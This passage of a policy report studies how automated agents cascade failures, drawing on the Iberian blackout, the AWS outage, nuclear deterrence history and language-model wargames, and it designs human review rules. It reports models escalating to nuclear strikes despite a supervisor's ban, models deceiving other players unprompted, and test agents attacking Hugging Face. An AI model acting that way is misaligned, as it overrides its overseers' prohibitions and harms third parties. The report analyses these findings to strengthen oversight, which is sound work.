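Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth through a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines raise it. So when a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, voltage rises in the rest of the grid.

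Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth between parts of the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol for such oscillations, cutting exports from Spain and reconnecting some lines. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). During the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage was then too low.

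The protocol dealt with the hazard it was written for but made another worse. People carried it out, so the problem was not a lack of human approval. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an article from the UK Energy Research Centre, concludes that Britain should look for unintended consequences in established procedures as the grid changes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points in Spain |
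| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

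Disconnecting a generator when the voltage is too high protects its equipment. During the blackout, however, each disconnection raised the voltage elsewhere, bringing other generators closer to their own limits. Some disconnections were also incorrect as local actions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants disconnected too early because their thresholds were below the required level, while others disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

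Two voltage rules also left no margin between them. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV for short periods, while some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. A generator could therefore disconnect even though both it and the grid operator had followed their rules. The valley's agencies should check their own thresholds for the same problem. If the water authority may raise the river to 6 metres and the hospital begins evacuating patients at 6 metres, a permitted release of water can trigger an evacuation.

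Small rooftop solar systems added to the problem by responding to the rising voltage in the same way. Data from two manufacturers showed that many switched themselves off. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of these systems. Automatic defence plans then cut off customers as designed, but the plans were built mainly for too little generation and low frequency, so they could not stop a cascade of excessive voltage.

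The successive losses of 355, 727 and 928 MW look like the result of a loop gain above 1, but three figures are too few to establish that. Rising voltage may also not explain every loss, because according to Power Magazine, another 208 MW of small wind and solar units had already reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons.

Nobody could have reviewed each of these disconnections, because only 22 seconds passed between the Granada failure and the loss of synchronism. At 12:32, about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was disconnected, and operators had to switch it on manually, which took longer than they had. They might have switched it on in the ten minutes after the oscillations ended if they had foreseen the voltage rise. The best opportunity came much earlier. Spain's renewable plants could have helped control the voltage, but the rules did not require them to. UKERC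 points out that the Spanish grid operator had noticed this and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

The conflict between the oscillation protocol and voltage control is relevant to language-model agents because any set of agents can successfully follow an agreed rule and still worsen something the rule does not mention. The physics of the grid is less relevant, since these agents do not change it and an agency would be unwise to put one in charge of a decision that takes a fraction of a second.

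### Amazon, October 2025: two automated processes in conflict

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. The disruption began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, which returns numerical addresses.

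AWS kept these address records up to date automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan for the records. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that one copy could continue if another failed. The company's own account, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, describes how two of the copies came into conflict:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
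2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor finally applied its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The faster Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the live one.

The deletion left the database's name with no address and put the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Checking a plan before applying it and deleting obsolete plans are both sensible. The failure arose because the check happened only once, at the start, and the clean-up did not test whether the plan it was deleting was in use.

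| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | Connections to the database begin to fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the fault to the address records |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the records by hand |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of an overloaded server manager |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing working equipment |
| 14:20 | The disruption ends |

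No one could have intervened between the old plan's arrival and its deletion. Only people could then repair the records, which took them 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the disruption came later, through other mechanisms.

While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's servers lost its temporary claims, or leases, on many of them. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that renewals expired before they were complete, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this, and the system recovered only after engineers reduced the incoming work. The same could happen with the valley's shared register of tasks. If the register fails for an hour, every agent may try to renew its claims in the minute the register returns.

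New servers then came into service before they had received their network settings. Automatic health checks treated working equipment as faulty and removed it, then restored it when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health checks and caused an automatic safeguard to remove more capacity. The connection errors stopped when engineers switched off the safeguard. They turned it back on that afternoon, after the servers had recovered.

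During the AWS outage, the company's customer support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had set it to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond. The account system did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The valley's agencies have decided what to do when a gauge reading is missing, but they also need a rule for a reading that arrives on time and is wrong.

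AWS controlled all of this software, which followed fixed rules, and could disable the Planner and the Enactors worldwide without asking anyone. In the valley, the water authority cannot switch off the county's agent, so a conflict between the two could last longer. Language-model agents are at least as exposed to stale data, because they may work for minutes from information they read at the start of a task. Each agent should therefore check its authority and the age of its data immediately before it acts, and ordinary software should block the action if the data is too old.

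### Errors that agents pass on as facts

A language-model agent can also turn a mistake into a clear and confident message. Suppose a resident calls to report water "coming over by the levee", and the county's agent records a breach. The hospital network's agent reads the record and requests vehicles to move patients. The county's agent then treats that request as confirmation of the breach. The log now holds reports from two agencies, but both come from one ambiguous call.

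As with the gauges, agents should count original observations, so every report should identify the observation behind it. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, propose checkpoints where one part of an AI system accepts another's output only if it passes certain tests. For example, the system could refer an output to a person when the model is very uncertain. The chapter sets out research directions without testing them. Reid and colleagues also note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so a test based on the model's own certainty would be weak. A water sensor behind the levee would provide a better check.

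Experiments suggest that the way agents are connected greatly affects how much faulty agents harm a system's performance. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the work of some agents in six systems, on tasks including programming and translation. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements. The researchers also let agents challenge each other's messages and added an inspector agent that reviewed and corrected them. These measures recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

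Separating the agents is not enough to contain errors, according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 preprint by Kim, Gu and colleagues. Agents working in isolation amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. The isolation that keeps agents from misleading each other also prevents them from catching each other's mistakes.

These results support checks on messages between agencies more strongly than they support any particular hierarchy. The agents worked on office and research tasks within a single system, and an inspector agent built on the same model might share the error it should catch. The valley also has no central coordinator that all four agencies would obey, but each agency can check the messages it receives. Suppose a false report reaches three other agents, and each has a 40% chance of acting on it and passing it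 to three more. Then k is 1.2, and the expected total is infinite. If checks against independent sensors stop half of these actions, k falls to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5.

Agents can also make the same choice without communicating. If a hospital lists 12 free beds and five ambulance services each send it 6 patients, 30 patients arrive for 12 beds. When the hospital is then listed as full, all five services may switch to the next one together. Trading programs that respond to the same prices can also move together, as the market crash of May 2010 showed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) constructs a similar scenario in which agents trading electricity follow one another and destabilise the market. The scenario illustrates how the problem could arise but does not estimate how often it would.

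Buying different models may not make the agents' choices independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one widely used set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. A safer fix is to change the rule so that each service has to reserve a bed before it sends a patient. The thirteenth request then fails immediately, and its agent looks elsewhere.

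### The damage that automatic protection prevents

Accounts of disasters can give a distorted picture of automatic protection, because it disconnects faulty equipment every day and its successes don't prompt international investigations. Without the relays, the overloads of 2003 could have destroyed lines and generators that take months to replace. In 2025, the lines between Spain and France also disconnected automatically, and the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. That disconnection probably kept the failure from reaching Germany, although other automatic disconnections had spread it within Spain.

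This is a good argument against removing automatic protection, but a weaker one for any particular setting, since some Spanish plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. It also applies poorly to language-model agents, which lack the relays' long record of routine use.

To judge the balance, the agencies would need to count every activation, including those that nobody noticed, and estimate what each one prevented and caused. Suppose an automatic shutdown prevents $500,000 of damage on average and a cascade costs $100 million. The shutdown is then worthwhile if it causes a cascade less than once in 200 activations. A run of 200 activations without a cascade would not prove that the rate is this low, because even at a true rate of 1.5%, three times the acceptable level, such a run would occur about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is acceptable, the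 agencies would need about 600 activations without a cascade, more than the valley will see in a century.

Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. ENTSO-E's panel simulated the Iberian grid and found that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning machinery would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe. Such results depend on how accurately the model represents the equipment, and many plants in Spain did not have the settings they were required to have.

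The agencies could also estimate k from small incidents. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even on ordinary days. The valley's agencies could likewise investigate each automated action and record whether it caused another. If 40 initial actions led to 10 further ones, k was about 0.2, because 10 of the 50 actions were caused by earlier ones. An estimate from quiet days will be too low for a crisis, because a hospital with empty beds absorbs patients that a full one would pass on. The agencies should estimate k separately for days when the hospitals are nearly full and the river is already high.

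## How automatic responses escalate between opposing parties

The agencies in the valley want the same outcome, so their agents harm each other only by mistake. Opponents, however, may design automatic responses to hurt each other, and they have reasons to hide how those responses work. Suppose two rival states, East and West, each use an agent to defend their own power grid against computer intrusions. When West's agent traces an intrusion to East, it disables some of East's servers. East's agent treats this as an attack and disables some of West's. The exchange can escalate even if both governments want it to end, because the agents may retaliate many times before any official hears about it.

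### Commitments that nobody can revoke

A government might accept this danger because the threat of an automatic response can deter a first attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can strengthen its position by giving up some of its freedom to choose. A threat to retaliate is often hard to believe, because retaliating after an attack may only add to the victim's losses. An opponent who expects the victim to back down will attack, but the attack is no longer worthwhile if the victim cannot back down.

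A threat of retaliation can deter an attack even if retaliation isn't certain. Suppose East gains 10 from attacking the grid if West gives in, and loses 100 if West retaliates. If *q* is the chance of retaliation, East breaks even when 10(1 − *q*) = 100*q*, or *q* = 1/11. Any higher chance deters East, provided East knows about it. West could therefore still deter the attack if it left the decision to an official who might refuse.

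Automation may make a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to gain credibility because people had less control over them. But such experiments use surveys to measure how people judge a threat, and governments in a real crisis may judge it differently.

The counter-argument is that an irrevocable commitment works only under conditions that opponents rarely meet. If East has never heard of West's system, the system can't deter East. If East misunderstands the trigger, East may activate the system without meaning to. And if a faulty sensor activates the system, West retaliates for something East never did.

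Two such commitments can also trigger each other. Suppose each state has a 1% chance per year of deliberately attacking the other. A commitment by one state cuts its opponent's chance of attacking to 0.2% per year, but adds a 0.6% chance per year of a false activation. The table sums these hypothetical risks, which are small enough that simple addition is a good approximation.

| Commitments in force | Deliberate attack | False activation | One system triggers the other | Yearly risk of conflict |
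|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| One side only | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Both sides, separate triggers | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0 | 1.6% |
| Both sides, triggers that interact | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

In the last row, West's system raises its alert level, and East's sensors misclassify the preparations as the start of an attack. Each government sees only that its own system reduces the risk. Neither can estimate the extra 0.7%, because it depends on the other side's trigger, which is usually secret.

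### Perimeter and launch on warning

The Soviet Union came close to building a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, describes Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If the system then found that it had lost contact with the high command and that sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. The designers considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

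Perimeter kept a human in the loop, but officers who believed their country had already been destroyed might not have shown much restraint. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not deter the United States in the way Schelling described. The American analyst Bruce Blair made it public in 1993.

Perimeter had another purpose, which it could serve even in secret. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, told *Wired* in 2009 that it was a safeguard against a hasty launch. A leader with an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The public evidence comes largely from the recollections of such officers, and nobody knows whether a frightened leader would have waited.

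Under a policy of *launch on warning*, a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. The policy deters an opponent from trying to destroy the missiles in their silos. However, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. After the military has assessed the warning and reached the president, he may have less than ten minutes to decide. Once the missiles are launched, he cannot recall them if the warning turns out to be false, as American warnings did in 1979 and 1980.

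A state that can still respond after an attack has less reason to hurry. Missile submarines at sea give a state this ability, since an attacker is unlikely to find them all. West could apply the same principle to its power grid. If it keeps backup control systems that an intruder cannot reach, it can spend a day establishing who attacked before it responds. This is especially useful if its agent runs on a language model, because the agent's output may name the wrong country with high stated confidence.

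### The railway timetables of 1914

Historians disagree about whether pre-arranged military plans helped start the First World War. By 1914 European armies relied on detailed railway timetables to move millions of men. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation two days later. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian mobilisation left it less time. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, although the quarrel had begun in the Balkans.

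A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules imposed the First World War on Europe's statesmen. Marc Trachtenberg disagreed in his article "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990), arguing that the leaders understood that mobilisation would probably mean war and chose it anyway. The German historian Fritz Fischer placed much more of the blame on Germany's leaders, who he believed were willing to bring about a war.

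The events provide evidence for both sides. On 29 July 1914 the Tsar withdrew an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from the Kaiser, so a person could still stop the process, although he reissued the order the next day. On 1 August the Kaiser wanted to send his whole army east and leave France alone. His chief of staff, Moltke, told him that nobody could change the plan in time. The head of the army's railway section later maintained that the change had been possible.

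More flexible plans might have preserved the peace if Taylor was right. But if Trachtenberg was right, people approved the escalation at each important step, and requiring another approval would have made little difference. A protocol should therefore give the person who reviews a response a realistic alternative, such as a smaller action that does not leave the country exposed. Agents on computer networks leave that person much less time to reconsider than the Tsar had.

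### Richardson's reaction model

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who also worked on weather forecasting, described arms races with two equations. In his model, each side builds up in response to the other, holds back because its own effort is costly, and has some grievance that would drive it even if the other side did nothing:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

For West and East, the symbols have these meanings:

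- *x* and *y* are the levels of hostile activity by West and East.
- *k* and *l* are their reactions to each other.
- *a* and *b* are their restraint.
- *g* and *h* are their grievances.

If both levels stop changing, West settles at

x = (b·g + k·h) / (a·b − k·l)

and East at y = (a·h + l·g) / (a·b − k·l). The two sides settle only if a·b is greater than k·l. In other words, restraint must outweigh reaction, with each taken as a product over both sides. One side can thus react more strongly than it restrains itself, as long as the other side makes up for it.

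In the next example, West's reaction is 0.9 and its restraint is 0.6. East's restraint is 0.8, and each side's grievance is 2.1. Only East's reaction changes.

| East's reaction (l) | Restraint (a·b) | Reaction (k·l) | West settles at | East settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 17 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 119 | 77 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 | Does not settle | Does not settle |

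Dividing k·l by a·b gives the loop gain, which rises from 0.56 to 0.94 and then to 1.13. West's level rises sevenfold between the first two rows although West has not changed its rules, so officials who test only their own agent would miss the increase.

The effect of speed is easier to see if the two sides take turns. Suppose each reply is 1.2 times as large as the act before it. The tenth reply is then about six times as large as the first act (1.2¹⁰ = 6.2). Agents that take five seconds per reply reach this point in 50 seconds. Officials who take thirty minutes per reply reach it in five hours and have ten opportunities to stop. If each reply is instead 0.9 times as large as the act before it, the tenth is about a third as large as the first act (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35) at either speed.

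Misperception can turn a shrinking exchange into a growing one. Suppose each side intends to reply with 0.9 times the damage of the last act, but overestimates by a third the damage it has suffered. Each reply then does 1.2 times the damage of the last act (0.9 × 4/3), while both sides believe they are showing restraint.

Unpredictable replies are also dangerous. Suppose each reply is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.3 times as large as the act before it. The average reply is 0.9 times as large, but in about 1 in 18 exchanges the tenth reply will be at least twice as large as the first act. Agents built on language models may vary in this way, so limiting their average reply is not enough, and each reply needs its own limit.

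Richardson fitted his model to the arms budgets of Europe's two alliances before the First World War. The fit was close, but it rested on only a few annual figures. The model also assumes that reactions never change, whereas governments can learn, become afraid or run out of money. Richardson wrote that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. They therefore describe two automatic agents better than two governments, at least while the agents still have targets to act on.

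### Experiments with people and language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a confrontation between China and the United States and its allies, in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, much as Schelling's argument would predict. Wong and colleagues warned that machines might be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempt to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game, so it can suggest how such a crisis might develop but not how likely it is.

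Later experiments put language models in the role of national leaders. In the best-known early example, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), one model played eight nations at once for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes this design and partly repeats it.

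Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting situations, running each simulation ten times. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only model without training on human feedback, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that violent and nuclear actions were nevertheless rare, and that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

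Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in 12 more recent models, including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Nuclear strikes occurred even when a supervisor had forbidden them. Telling an agent not to do something is therefore no substitute for limits that other software enforces.

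#### Accidents and deadlines

Payne's experiment allowed bluffing and misunderstanding. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both leaders acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

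No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Payne finds support for Schelling's ideas about commitment but also reports that conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. This result counts against building two automatic deterrents that face each other, since such systems are meant to be credible.

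The games also had an accident rule, under which the program had a small probability of replacing a leader's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the affected leader knew it was an accident, and the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate act. All-out strategic nuclear war occurred three times. In two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme, though already very severe, action that the rule escalated to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war itself. Counting the nuclear wars in these games therefore overstates how often the models chose to start one.

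Small chances of an accident add up quickly over a crisis. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two leaders together made about 31 choices per game. Assuming each choice had a 5% chance of an accident, about 80% of games would have contained at least one. An automatic exchange at five seconds per reply would reach 31 choices in under three minutes.

Deadlines changed the outcomes too. Claude won all its open-ended games but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. These rates are imprecise because there were only 9 open-ended games and 12 with deadlines. Still, agencies that test an agent without time pressure cannot assume it will behave the same way when a protocol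 gives it ten minutes to act.

#### Inconsistent answers

A model whose answers vary is a poor basis for deterrence, because an opponent cannot learn what will provoke a response. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model advised and added sentences describing, for example, a threat to the state's survival. Each model answered every version five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

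In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation (58%). All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. The added sentences raised the nuclear rate for three models.

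The benchmark used single questions with no opponent to reply, so the results do not measure how escalation builds between parties. It also has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether a difference between the advice for North Korea and the advice for France reflects sensible strategy or stereotype.

#### Measures that reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could restrain a model. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with limited safety training, in the neutral starting situation from Rivera and colleagues' experiment. They lowered its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

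| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less than the de-escalation instruction, reducing scores by 8%. In the runs with the instruction, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation to zero. That average represents only about six nuclear actions across the ten original runs, so the drop to zero is weaker evidence than the lower scores.

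The changes reduced escalation but did not stop it. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 with no change, 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support using these changes when a model advises a planner, but provide little evidence about an agent that retaliates before anyone has read its advice.

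### Do simulated crises predict real behaviour?

These experiments may not show what a deployed agent would do. The models choose from options written by researchers, sometimes while playing a ruthless leader, and their choices harm no one. They may be imitating novels and strategy textbooks. A military system would have different instructions and restrictions, and probably a newer model.

A nuclear-option rate of 23% in invented scenarios does not mean that a deployed model would threaten nuclear war in 23% of crises. The menu of options can also distort the answers, so Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues repeated some prompts with "None of the above" as an option. Payne argues that simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers compare them with known patterns of human reasoning.

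Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis to language models and national security experts. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Because both groups faced the same crisis, the menu of available actions alone cannot explain the difference, although the experts were also playing a game.

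Someone who wants to give an agent authority needs evidence that it will behave safely, and these experiments do not provide it. If small changes in wording alter a model's choices, its behaviour in an unfamiliar crisis is hard to predict. Anyone who dismisses Rivera and colleagues' results because their crisis was simulated must also dismiss the encouraging 57% reduction that Elbaum and Panter achieved in a similar simulation.

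Evidence from outside the simulations is limited but worrying. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which weakens the argument that dangerous behaviour will stay inside the exercise, although the attack was not retaliation between states.

### Communication between opponents

In Payne's games, the leader affected by an accident knew that the act was unintended, but the opponent did not. A reliable way to share this information can stop an escalation based on a misunderstanding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, important messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following year. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

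A communication channel can fail even when the equipment works. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse to talk because it wants to show anger, or because nobody on duty has authority to say anything.

The message must also be believable, since a real attacker could claim an accident to delay the response. East would be more convincing if it stopped the agent, identified the servers it had used, and gave West a way to check that the activity had ended. The two sides have to agree beforehand on what evidence to share, because neither will want to reveal details of its networks for the first time during a crisis.

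Agents can also escalate faster than officials can talk. If agents exchange replies every five seconds, the exchange will have grown sixfold before an interpreter joins the call, so human communication helps only if the agents hold their replies while officials talk. Officials can pass on only what they know. In the week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, a government that asked "Is this yours?" might have received an honest but false denial.

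### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents after their presidents met in Washington in September 2026. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

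In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue was meant to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

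Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. It reports that Xi called for closer communication about AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The leaders may have discussed the channel privately, but nothing in the account indicates that the channel had begun operating.

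Bessent described the main result on AI in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

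The agreement as Bessent described it covers more than earlier promises about nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, had already said in some form that humans would control decisions to use them. However, "involved" could describe an officer who approves each action, one who supervises the system and can intervene, or one who only switched it on. The exchange between East and West over servers might also never count as a major military action, although it could lead to one.

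Much of what officials would need in order to use either agreement remained unpublished in late November 2026.

| Subject | What the governments or officials have said | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | The channel is for AI incidents; Bessent spoke of serious ones | Whether this covers a stolen model, a suspected intrusion or an attack by a company's stray agent |
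| Staffing | The two governments will set up the channel | Which body answers on each side, at what hours, and with what authority and technical help |
| Response times | Nothing specific | How soon a side must report, how soon the other must answer, and what agents do in the meantime |
| Military decisions | Humans will be involved in major actions | What "major" and "involved" mean, and how either side would check |

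Outside observers have pointed out the same gaps. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that after the September meeting, neither government had explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would operate or which body would use it. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the definition would cover a market crash and who would sit at each end of the channel. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if one country's agents reached sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

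Each government also has to learn about incidents before it can report them. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and neither does the White House accord that leading companies signed in September. China's government has broad authority over companies, but several ministries and agencies share responsibility, and some lack the technical expertise to assess advanced models. Lee and Hedlin recommend binding tests and independent audits in the United States, and a clearer division of work in China between the bodies with authority and those with expertise.

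Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agency whose agents could reach systems in the other country should not write a protocol that relies on the channel until the governments publish the missing details. It can name its own contact in the national government, agree on what evidence that official would need, and forbid its agents to retaliate.

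## Keeping human review timely and real

A duty officer who reviews the evacuation alert protects the valley only if her answer can change what happens. A promise to keep people "involved", like the one Bessent described, leaves open whether it can. The officer needs five things:

- Authority to refuse. If she has to ask her director before she can say no, the director is the real reviewer and should get the call.
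- Enough information to judge this action, such as the direct readings of both gauges and a map of the streets that will receive the alert.
- Enough time, including the time the request waits before she opens it.
- A real alternative. If she can also tell people to prepare, she doesn't have to choose between moving 12,000 people and doing nothing.
- A known default in case she does not answer.

Responsibility requires much the same conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two tests of human control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and investigators must be able to trace that behaviour to someone who understood it and could influence it. Approval by an officer who cannot interpret the request meets neither test.

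The layout of the request matters too. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which language-model agents turn an operator's spoken or written command into separate tasks for emergency drones. The operator previews and confirms the drones' movements before they start. Merritt and colleagues also warn that strong alerts can narrow an operator's attention and make her lose track of the overall situation.

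### When nobody answers

If the reviewer doesn't respond, the agent holds the action under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. A rule that has the agent request approval, but lets it act after ten minutes without a reply, is therefore a veto rule.

Suppose officers miss one request in five. When they answer, they catch 80% of false activations and wrongly reject 5% of real crises, as in the earlier examples.

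| | Approval (hold if silent) | Veto (act if silent) |
|---|---|---|
| False activations that go ahead | 16% | 36% |
| Real crises in which the agent does not act | 24% | 4% |

In both rows the difference is 20 percentage points, which is the share of requests that nobody answers. With the deputy as a backup, the share of unanswered requests falls to 4%, and the difference falls to 4 percentage points. An agency that cannot agree on a default can reduce the effect of that choice by making sure that someone answers.

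Holding for human review suits an action that the agency cannot undo, such as opening the spillway gates or retaliating against another party, provided that waiting still leaves a way to limit the damage. Acting without review suits the ambulance diversion, because a mistake there does limited harm and a long delay may do more.

A veto also works only if the notice reaches someone. If the storm has cut off the officer's phone, her silence is not consent. The agent should start counting the ten minutes only when her device confirms that it has displayed the notice, and the agencies should set a separate rule for what happens if no confirmation comes.

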